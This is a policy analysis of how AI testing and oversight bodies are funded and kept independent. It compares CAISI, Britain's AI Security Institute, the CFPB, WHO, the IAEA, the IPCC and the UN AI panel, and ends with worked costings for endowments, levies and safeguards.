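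The increase is tied to specific work. About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and the other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations that promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Measuring whether a model helps someone attack a computer network is already hard, and measuring "American values" is harder because the term will mean something different to the next administration. NIST's target for 2027 is eight published test reports with the extra money and four without it. Publication lets outsiders check CAISI's work, but a target that counts reports may favour quick tests over a long investigation of one difficult model.

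According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, Congress is still negotiating funding levels and protective language as of early December 2026, and the current stopgap funding expires on 11 December.

### New names and new instructions in 2025

Both national bodies have been renamed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the change, and the company has generally supported testing for the dangers the institute still works on.

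In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security. Among other tasks, he told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which made a body that began by testing AI companies' products, in part, their advocate abroad.

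This emphasis has lasted. CAISI's focus areas in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) include supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. The list also includes secure deployment, which is closer to the original job. The list is very favourable to AI companies, but they didn't pay for it, and an administration has its own reasons to go easy on American companies if it wants them to beat Chinese ones. The list is evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if someone can show that the industry brought it about.

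The testing institutes kept doing much of the same work after they were renamed. Britain's institute continued to study how people might lose control of AI systems, and in July 2025 it started a grant programme on the subject. CAISI kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that year it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed. But its most critical public evaluation in 2025 was of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models may have deserved the criticism, but choosing to evaluate them also suited the administration.

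A minister or commerce secretary could change all these instructions quickly because neither body had a statute. The bill that a House committee unanimously advanced in June 2026 would give CAISI a statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the president has requested for 2027. Authorisation only permits the funding, so appropriators would still have to vote to provide it.

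The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reports. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew another that would have lifted a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire.

The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Democrats then take control of both houses and could write a different one, though they would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a wider framework that would put CAISI into federal law and override many state AI laws. Depending on which laws it overrode, the framework could secure CAISI while removing New York's new office, which is funded by a levy.

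### Money beyond the yearly vote: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. The regulators that had shared this work before the financial crisis included the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was lenient with Washington Mutual. Congress wanted to protect the new bureau from both the firms it oversaw and legislators friendly to them.

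The bureau therefore gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which earns interest on the bonds it holds. The director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs and requests it, and the Federal Reserve must pay up to a cap. The law set this cap at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted each year for rising labour costs. In fiscal 2025, the cap was about $823 million.

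For more than a decade, the bureau used this freedom against very large companies. In 2022 it ordered the bank Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled loans and accounts, including a $1.7 billion penalty. That penalty was about thirty times FINRA's largest fine, which was against Robinhood, though the comparison is rough because Wells Fargo is far bigger and its misconduct affected millions of customers.

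**The Supreme Court upholds the design.** Trade associations for payday lenders argued that the funding method violated the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from an identified source for identified purposes, and that the 2010 law met this definition. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the arrangement let the bureau escape Congress's constitutional control over spending.

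**Congress cuts the cap.** The ruling protected the bureau from a lawsuit, but Congress could still change the statute. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to reduce the cap to zero in a budget bill, using a special procedure that requires only a simple majority. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, decided that the change didn't qualify for that procedure. Republicans lowered the cap to 6.5% instead, and the bill became law that July. This reduced the bureau's maximum funding for fiscal 2025 to about $446 million. Its permanent funding had gone uncut for fifteen years, until a party that wanted to cut it controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress.

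A second weakness of the design was that the bureau receives money only when its director requests it. Since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, the president has been able to dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve.

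In November 2025 the administration went further and argued that the bureau couldn't legally draw any money. By statute, its funds come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". Since 2022 the Fed had generally paid out more in interest than it took in. The bureau therefore had nothing to draw on if "earnings" means profit, but plenty if it means income before expenses.

A judge rejected the profit interpretation at the end of December, and the bureau requested money again in January 2026. Two other judges had ruled similarly by September, when another federal judge found the attempt to halt funding unlawful and unconstitutional, as Berry (2026) reports in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*.

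The courts kept the money flowing, but they couldn't make the bureau use it in the old way. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which Congress's audit office published on 1 December 2026, describes what happened after the new leadership changed its priorities:

- The bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases.
- It has since started one new enforcement case. It used to start between 8 and 56 a year.
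- Its staff fell by 679 people, almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures.
- A further plan, now in litigation, would cut the workforce by 67%. That would leave fewer than 600 people.

The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce regulatory burdens and respect the limits of its authority. Its leaders may believe this, but the firms it supervises are affected much as they would be if they had captured the bureau.

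The lower cap can't explain why the bureau brought only one enforcement case, because $446 million would pay for many more. The main cause was the president's control over the director. Guaranteed funding protected the bureau well from hostile legislators but very little from a hostile president. An AI regulator funded the same way, with a head who is as easy to remove, would have the same problem.

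Other legal protections can help against staff cuts. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the bureau's workforce, according to Berry's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (2026). The bureau also exists by statute, so a president can't abolish it alone. Neither CAISI nor Britain's institute has that protection.

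Both parties now want to change the law, in opposite directions. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore the bureau's old funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Vought told a House panel in July that the bureau shouldn't exist in its current form and urged lawmakers to restrict its funding and powers further (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*). Before the midterms, Democrats were planning tougher scrutiny of the bureau's leaders if they won (Williams, 2026, *Democrats preview tough oversight of CFPB post midterms*). From January they can call hearings and demand documents. Restoring the 12% cap is less likely while the president, who wanted to stop the funding, can veto the bill.

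### Access that a budget can't buy

The government AI testers in Washington and London mostly have to ask companies for access, whereas a bank examiner can demand a bank's records. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST published only a summary of the agreements, which provided for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on safety research. It didn't publish how many days the testers would get, which safeguards the companies would switch off for them, or what would happen if a company refused.

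Britain has published somewhat more, including short, legally non-binding memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2025. They cover much besides testing, such as AI in public services and investment in Britain. In its memorandum, OpenAI promises to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. The institute, which has also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, is therefore negotiating for access while other officials in the same government are trying to attract the same companies as suppliers and investors.

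These arrangements showed their weakness in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in late September that the institute wouldn't get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. About two weeks later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

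If the Telegraph's account is right, the companies may have been willing to share their models all along. The British institute would then have depended for access on the US government, which neither funded it nor answered to British voters. Even doubling the institute's budget would not let Britain overrule Washington. The £120 million that HM Treasury announced later in October will pay for more tests, but only if the institute has access to models.

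A statute could give testers a right of access, but the American bill wouldn't. The House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* says the bill would strengthen "voluntary collaboration" between government and industry.

A developer that refuses access to CAISI or the British institute risks mainly bad publicity, but the European Union can fine it. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand access to general-purpose models in order to evaluate them. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to models on the EU market, so it doesn't guarantee an examination before release, and a company could delay a European launch and sell the model elsewhere.

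### Computers and people

Public money can buy computing power more easily than access to closed models. The British institute has priority on public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Its researchers can download an open model and study it there for as long as they like. But a closed model normally runs on the developer's own machines. Unless both sides agree otherwise, the developer can limit how much the testers use the model and may be able to see what they ask it.

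Low public pay is a harder problem. NIST would pay most of the scientists and engineers in its 34 new posts either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. All 34 salaries total $4.9 million a year. In 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, each about twenty times NIST's total for the 34 posts. Few researchers get such offers, but ordinary pay at a frontier developer is also several times what NIST can offer. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for a civil servant but low for the field.

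Both bodies therefore recruit people who care more about the work than the pay, or who want the experience before moving to a company. Testers who hope for a company job could be lenient, but they could also be tougher, since AI companies hire people who are good at finding faults in their models. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger in AI.

### Company money in public programmes

Some public programmes also take money from AI companies. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers who study how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend. It began in 2025 with £15 million from public bodies, foundations and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and funding had reached £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

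This dependence is mild because the project funds research and doesn't evaluate anyone's model. OpenAI said its money wouldn't influence which projects won grants. If OpenAI withdrew, there would be fewer grants, but the institute's testers would still have their salaries. The greater risk is that officials will avoid research topics that might embarrass a contributor.

The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab relies on companies far more. The Treasury is putting in £100 million and says OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The £200 million is presumably what the companies would charge for that use, so providing it should cost them less. But the lab may build its methods around these models and find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

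The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so it won't be judging the two companies. The AI Security Institute does test their models, and the same AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, speaks for both bodies. A minister who receives a critical report about OpenAI must now also consider the company's large gift. In the same announcement, Narayan said Britain must not rely entirely on technology built overseas.

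### Can voters correct it?

The case for political control is that somebody has to decide what an overseer is for, and voters can remove politicians but not Meta's executives or a foundation's trustees. If a majority wants a regulator to promote growth, officials who disagree have no obvious right to overrule it. On this view, the changes of 2025 were democratic, because Trump had campaigned against the previous administration's AI policy and won.

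Elections can correct how a public body is run, but only imprecisely. As Stigler pointed out about oil quotas, people vote for a whole programme at once, and few will choose a president because of how CAISI tests models. Correction also takes years. If the CFPB's old leadership returned in 2029, it would have to rebuild a staff that had lost hundreds of experienced people, and some of the abandoned cases would be too old to bring.

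Voters also need to know what officials did. GAO reports that the CFPB answered many of its questions but not those about supervisory trends and priorities, which left Congress and the public with limited information. Voters have little chance of learning how a regulator chooses its cases if Congress's auditors can't find out.

The American government's reviews of AI models in 2026 are even harder to judge from outside. An executive order in June created a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The order took effect, unlike the later draft for a private AI regulator. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

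The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies two problems. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also sets no criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. A company that gets early access to the strongest models can fix its own weaknesses or build products before its competitors do, and any company the government leaves out can't tell which requirement it failed to meet.

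This arrangement would allow favouritism, though nothing public shows that it has happened. Officials froze Anthropic's models but let OpenAI launch GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, perhaps because Anthropic's models were more dangerous or because officials were still working out what to do. But a government that wanted to punish one developer and reward another could have done the same. Suspicion of favouritism is harmful even if none occurred, because a developer that thinks decisions depend on political goodwill has more reason to spend on lobbying than on safety.

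Some of the secrecy is justified, since a published test of hacking ability might teach people how to hack. That doesn't explain why the criteria for trusted partners are missing. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish the criteria, and that federally funded research centres check the classified assessments. These centres take no money from developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model counts as frontier. But they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. They would probably catch technical errors that the agency had missed, but they would be in a weaker position to object if the administration were favouring a company.

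## Can an international AI body rely on contributions from states?

In autumn 2026, a decision in Washington apparently kept Britain's testers from accessing new American models, and Britain had no say in it. An international body would give many governments a say in how it tests AI, and those governments would normally fund it.

States could pay in two ways. An assessed contribution is the yearly fee that a member state owes an organisation, and a formula sets the amount. A voluntary contribution is a gift, so the state chooses the amount, may earmark it for particular work and can stop giving. Assessed contributions resemble a compulsory levy, except that nobody can force a state to pay. An AI body that used the United Nations' formula would get its two largest payments from the United States and China, which are home to nearly all the leading AI companies.

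### When a state doesn't pay its dues

The UN's formula for member contributions starts from each country's share of the world economy, gives poor and indebted countries a discount, and caps any state's share at 22%. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22%, China about 20%, Japan about 7% and Germany just under 6%. The World Health Organization (WHO) adjusts the same scale for its own membership, as WHO's *Assessed contributions* explains.

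A state can lose its vote in the UN General Assembly for not paying its dues, but only once it owes at least two full years' worth. A large payer can therefore withhold a great deal of money without losing its vote. In February 2026, the United States owed the UN's regular budget about $2 billion. When a reporter asked Secretary-General António Guterres why he was confident that it would pay, he replied that "obligations are obligations," according to remarks published by the United Nations.

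The UN's rules made late payment more harmful. If the UN billed its members $100 million but received and spent only $80 million, it had to take the "unspent" $20 million off their next bills, even though it had never received that money. The General Assembly agreed in 2026 to end this practice, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*.

### How gifts overtook dues at the World Health Organization

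WHO once got most of its money from dues. In 1982 its member states froze the part of the budget that dues paid for, while governments and other donors kept donating. By the early 1990s donations exceeded dues, according to the historians Theodore Brown, Marcos Cueto and Elizabeth Fee (2006).

| Period | Share of WHO's budget from assessed contributions |
|---|---|
| 1986–87 | About 55% |
| Early 1990s | About 46% |
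| 2020–21 | 16% |
| 2026–27 | About a quarter |
| 2030–31 (target) | 50% of the core budget |

Donors' earmarks affected what WHO could do. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, its director-general, Margaret Chan, said its budget was highly earmarked and so "driven by what I call donor interests". WHO had roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises, from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. Lack of money slowed its response, but so did its officials, who waited months before declaring an international emergency.

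More than half of the $5.5 billion that the Gates Foundation gave WHO between 2000 and 2024 was for polio. WHO's members had already chosen to eradicate polio, so the gifts didn't impose an outside goal. But WHO offices in several African countries came to rely on polio money to pay staff who also did other work, so those jobs were at risk whenever polio funding fell.

Stuckler, King and colleagues (2008) compared how WHO spent its regular budget and its voluntary contributions. A larger share of the voluntary money went to infectious diseases, although chronic illnesses such as heart disease cause most deaths. The same organisation spent both, so its staff's preferences can't easily explain the gap. Donors may have had good reasons, because infections, unlike heart disease, cross borders. An AI body funded by earmarked gifts might similarly have plenty of money to test whether models help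 with cyberattacks, which worry rich governments, but very little to test models in languages that few people in rich countries speak.

According to WHO, its members agreed in 2022 to raise their dues in steps until they cover half the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20% increase in 2023 and another in May 2025, even though many governments were cutting foreign aid by then. But dues now cover a larger share of the budget partly because the budget has shrunk. Devex's *WHO grapples with deepening funding shortfall* reports that WHO expected a little over $1 billion in dues for 2026–27. That is about a quarter of the $4.2 billion budget its members approved, but it would have been only a fifth of the $5.3 billion WHO had first planned.

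### What the American exit cost

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. The United States had supplied about 18% of WHO's funding, most of it as voluntary contributions. It left without paying roughly $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. Under a 1948 resolution of the US Congress, the country was supposed to settle its debts before leaving, but WHO had no way to collect them.

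WHO cut its planned budget by $1.1 billion and was still $1.5 billion short when members approved the smaller budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*. By the World Health Assembly of May 2026, the remaining gap was 15%, or about $630 million, Health Policy Watch reports. Much of the saving came from staff cuts. WHO had 9,401 staff in January 2025 and expected to lose 2,371 posts, about a quarter, by June 2026.

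A body with dozens of donors can still have programmes that depend on one of them. The American share of WHO funding averaged 18%, but an internal WHO document described by the Associated Press in early 2025 showed that American money paid for 95% of the organisation's tuberculosis work in Europe.

If WHO had been funded entirely by dues, it would have lost a slightly larger share of its budget, 22%, when the United States left. But its managers could have decided what to cut and spread the loss across all its work. Higher dues protect an organisation much better from changes in donors' preferences than from a member's departure.

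New donors have replaced some of the American money. Health Policy Watch lists Mongolia and Cambodia among the first-time contributors and reports that China promised $50 million a year. With the United States gone, China owes more in dues than any other member.

### Nuclear inspectors and climate scientists

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, is closer to what many people want for AI. Its inspectors have to visit the same sites year after year, so the agency can't wait for a donor to take an interest. Member states' dues fund its regular budget of more than €400 million a year, and over a third of that goes to inspections. Inspected countries pay dues too, but they are not billed for their own inspections.

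The United States pays about a quarter of the International Atomic Energy Agency's dues, more than any other state. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium were not authentic. Both statements undercut the American case for a war that began less than two weeks later. The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei before giving way, but it kept paying its dues throughout.

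This is unusually strong evidence of actual independence, because the stakes for the payer were high. Dues probably weren't the only reason, since the American government also wanted inspectors in Iran and North Korea and so had more to lose than the agency did by cutting off the money. Even this agency has needed voluntary contributions for new work. Checking Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal cost an estimated €9.2 million a year, and voluntary contributions covered part of that because members had been reluctant to let the regular budget grow.

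The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, charges no dues. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, and governments choose how much to give to a trust fund. Most of the fund pays for people from developing and former communist countries to attend meetings. Some governments also pay for the offices that support the authors, and two UN agencies provide the two senior posts in its secretariat, according to the IPCC (2025).

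This makes the IPCC very cheap, but it may run out of money before it finishes its current round of reports. It took in 3.8 million Swiss francs in 2025 and spent 6.9 million, leaving 14.7 million at the start of 2026 (IPCC, 2026). If gifts stay at that level and it spends as planned, the fund will be empty by the end of 2028. Gifts would have to more than double to match its planned spending. The IPCC could survive on its present income if it held every meeting online from 2027 and stopped translating its new reports, but those cuts would probably hurt poorer countries most.

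There is little sign that donors have used the trust fund to change the IPCC's conclusions. Governments have a more direct way to do this, since they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes this approval process as a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding.

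### Who pays for the UN's AI panel?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles the IPCC more than the nuclear agency. Its 40 experts assess existing research on AI in annual reports. They can't inspect companies or set rules. Sorbonne Université's *Open Call for candidates* describes membership as a "non-remunerated position".

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without giving it a budget of its own. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources", meaning from money the UN already has. It also encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute voluntarily, provided they do so publicly. It doesn't cap company money or ban gifts from AI developers, so Google or OpenAI could pay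 for the panel's next meeting if the gift was disclosed.

The membership rules also allow employees of AI companies to serve, though they exclude UN employees and let no more than two members share an employer or a nationality. Joëlle Barral, for example, came to the panel from Google DeepMind. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but they are unpaid and need other income, and AI companies employ a large share of the world's AI experts. The IPCC, the climate panel, has less of this problem because its authors work mostly at universities and public institutes.

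In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by the founder of eBay, and says it could not have done its work without them. No AI company appears among the donors. Two members of the panel's small secretariat handle fundraising and logistics. In June 2026, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly that a meeting in Madrid had been crucial to the report and asked governments to keep paying for such meetings (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)).

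Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts, no conditions and no split between cash and help in kind. They stress that this isn't evidence of capture. But a list of donors' names is hard to reconcile with the "full transparency" that the General Assembly asked for, because readers can't tell whether one donor gave 10% of the money or 90%. Tucker and colleagues want the amounts published, which the panel could do at almost no cost, and national gifts pooled so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

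The panel is better protected from governments' editing than the IPCC. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Its future is less certain, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms at a review in 2027. The panel's first full annual report is due that year, so its members will be writing the report while governments decide whether the panel should continue as it is.

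The United States, a very large contributor to the UN, already opposes the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the members and then voted against. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favour. The United States has no special power to end the panel, but American arrears are squeezing the UN's regular budget, which the office that supports the panel depends on. The panel so far lacks the predictable resources that Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* calls a precondition for trust in it.

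### New proposals, but no budget

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The statement also calls for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation of AI. It does not specify who would pay for any of this.

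Guterres went further on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Neither The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) nor Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports any proposal for funding that oversight. But according to Xinhua, the summit's closing declaration called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

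Early diplomatic statements normally leave out the budget, since a figure gives doubtful governments an easy reason not to sign. But verification costs much more than a scientific report. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends more on inspections in a month than the IPCC's trust fund spends in a year.

### If the largest payers are also the companies' home states

Here is how an invented AI body costing $100 million a year might divide its bill:

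| Way of dividing the cost | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | $22 million | $20 million | $58 million |
| Only the 21 countries behind the September statement pay | $0 | $0 | $100 million, of which Germany pays about $30 million |
| By share of leading AI computing power | $75 million | $15 million | $10 million |

The last row uses the UN panel's figures for the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Charging the countries that develop the most AI would leave the body dependent on a single government, though it may seem fair. The middle row leaves out both home states and makes Germany the dominant payer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that Britain, France, Japan and India hadn't signed the statement either. Together with the United States and China, they owe about 58% of the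 UN's dues, while the signatories owe less than a fifth.

Companies can use their home state's funding of an international body to put pressure on it, as has happened at WHO. According to Brown, Cueto and Fee, the United States withheld its WHO dues in 1985, partly in protest at the organization's programme on essential medicines, which American drug companies opposed. In 2003 the Sugar Association, an American trade group, threatened to ask Congress to cut off WHO's $406 million in American funding unless WHO withdrew a report advising people to get less than 10% of their calories from added and similar sugars.

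WHO didn't give in on either occasion. It still publishes its list of essential medicines, and it released the sugar report. However, the diet strategy its members adopted in 2004 left out the 10% figure, after the American government had criticised the science behind the report. The trade group's threat may have mattered little, because governments negotiated the strategy and could have dropped the figure without threatening WHO's funding. AI companies could also try to influence an international tester through governments, and they are more important to the American economy than sugar producers are.

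Having both countries as members might reduce the danger. Each would probably want lenient tests for its own companies and strict ones for its rival's, so neither could easily get its way through the budget. But they might agree to keep the body weak, since both would rather not let foreign inspectors into their most advanced laboratories. A lower cap on any one state's share would help against pressure from one country but not against such an agreement. Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, proposed a cap of 10% to 12% for the UN in 1985, but its members never adopted it.

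The American money would be fairly easy to replace in a body of this size. If the United States left and the other members covered its $22 million, Germany's bill under the UN scale would rise from about $5.7 million to $7.3 million. But the other members couldn't replace access to American companies' unreleased models, which the American government can restrict whether or not it pays dues.

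## How could a permanent AI body be financed, and what would each way cost?

A national AI body also needs funding, but it doesn't have to persuade dozens of governments to provide it. To compare the options, suppose the body costs $50 million a year and oversees five companies, A to E, which earn 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of their industry's revenue.

The companies are made up, but the $50 million budget is realistic. In *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a state commission regulating frontier AI companies would cost "tens of millions of dollars annually". The $50 million also falls between the budgets of CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

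### Paying once

An endowment is a fund that a body invests and keeps, spending only the returns. To find the size it needs, divide the yearly cost by the share of the fund that the body can safely spend each year:

$50 million ÷ 0.04 = $1.25 billion.

At a more cautious 3%, the body needs about $1.67 billion, and at 5%, $1 billion. A rate of 4% is safe if, for example, investments earn 6% a year and the body's costs rise by 2%. But the cost of testing AI could rise much faster, because larger models take more computing power to test and testers' pay rises with pay in the AI industry. If costs rose by 6% a year, as fast as the investments grew, $1.25 billion would last only about 25 years.

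A smaller trust only postpones the next request for money. The body would spend a $150 million trust in three years if the trust earned nothing, and a 4% return would add about three months. If Meta's first $280 million for the Oversight Board had been invested as an endowment earning 4%, the Board would have received about $11 million a year, roughly a fifth of what it was spending.

Companies would prefer yearly payments to an endowment for ordinary commercial reasons, even if they had no wish to keep the body dependent on them. If the five split the $1.25 billion by revenue, A would pay $500 million at once and E would pay $62.5 million. If they expect to earn 10% on their own investments, they would together give up $125 million a year to provide the body with $50 million a year.

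The fund's investments can create a conflict of interest too. A fund that tracks the American stock market holds many shares in AI companies and their suppliers, so a report that damaged those companies could slightly reduce the body's wealth. Trustees could avoid this by buying government bonds, but they would probably have to plan on spending only 3% of the fund a year, which would raise the endowment needed by more than $400 million.

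An endowment protects a body even when it does its job badly. If the staff become lenient or keep testing for outdated dangers, nobody can cut the body's funding in response. A legislature could keep the power to change the body's duties or replace its board, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how much politicians can do to a regulator just by choosing its leaders.

### Paying every year

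If the five companies pay in proportion to revenue, A owes $20 million a year. The other rows show what happens if A leaves and the rest cover its share, or if no company may pay more than a quarter of the budget:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata levy | $20m | $15m | $7.5m | $5m | $2.5m |
| A leaves and the others cover its share | $0 | $25m | $12.5m | $8.3m | $4.2m |
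| No company pays more than 25% | $12.5m | $12.5m | $12.5m | $8.3m | $4.2m |

The companies have to pay the amounts in the second row only if the levy is compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, B has good reason to refuse to pay $10 million more because a competitor left. If all four remaining companies refuse to pay more, the body loses 40% of its income. It needs a reserve of $30 million to keep its full budget for 18 months without A. Building that reserve over five years adds $6 million a year, or 12%, to the companies' payments.

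A large company may also never join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If A never joined, the body would have to start with $30 million a year or persuade the others to pay two-thirds more.

The 25% cap makes the body less dependent on A, but it costs C, D and E exactly as much as A's departure would. The cap can't go below 20% when only five companies pay. Public money could cover the $10 million that the cap takes off A's and B's bills, which would spare the smaller companies the extra charge. The government would then supply a fifth of the budget.

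### The five tests

The main ways of paying for the same $50 million body give very different answers to the first section's five questions:

| Source | Who fixes the amount | How long it lasts | Who can stop it | Largest payer's share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 billion endowment | Founders, once | Indefinitely, if returns keep up with costs | Nobody, unless the law changes | None after the founding | The trust's purpose |
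| $150 million trust | The founder | Three years | The founder, by not adding more | 100% with one founder | The trust's purpose |
| Foundation grants | Each donor | Usually a few years | Each donor, at renewal | Varies | Often earmarked |
| Voluntary dues | The members | Until a member's notice expires | Each member, for its own share | 40% | Whatever members will accept |
| Compulsory levy | A legislature or supervisor | Until the law changes or expires | A legislature or court | 40%, but A can't refuse | Set by law |
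| Fees for each review | The body and its client | One review | The client, if it can go elsewhere | 40% if fees follow revenue | The agreed scope |
| Appropriation | The legislature | Usually one year | The legislature, or officials who delay payment | 100% | Set by the legislature |
| Dues from states | The member states | One budget period | Each state, for its own share | 22% on the UN's scale | Few, unless states also give earmarked gifts |

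A pays 40% of the money under both the levy and the voluntary dues, but it can threaten to withhold its share only when the dues are voluntary. A, B and C together pay 85% of the levy, so they could still lobby the legislature jointly.

### Safeguards and the failures they prevent

Most of these arrangements can be improved with a few rules, each aimed at a particular failure:

- **Someone other than the payers sets the budget.** Otherwise, companies can keep the body too small to investigate them. In the example, a supervisor would fix the $50 million and the formula would tell A what it owes.
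- **Payments run for several years.** This reduces the fear that one harsh ruling will cost the body next year's money. A might commit $60 million over three years. The companies' terms should end in different years, or the whole budget will come up for renewal at once.
- **A payer must give notice before leaving.** This stops a company from cutting off money straight after a bad report. If A must give a year's notice, the body needs a reserve of only $10 million to cover the full 18 months.
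- **A cap limits any one payer's share.** A single departure then does less damage. The 25% cap reduces the largest possible loss from $20 million to $12.5 million.
- **A third party collects the money.** Staff who have to chase A for a late payment may hesitate to open a case against it. A tax office could collect the levy and pass on a twelfth of the budget each month, provided the law forbids it to hold the money back.
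- **The body keeps a reserve.** It can then continue an investigation while a payer is late, in court or gone.
- **The body publishes its accounts.** Outsiders can then see how much the body depends on A.
- **Staff must wait before joining a payer.** Examiners may otherwise go easy on a company they hope to work for.

The last rule would cost the body $2.5 million a year, or 5% of its budget, if ten people left for the five companies each year and the body paid each of them $250,000 to wait twelve months. An unpaid wait would be cheaper but would make it harder to hire people.

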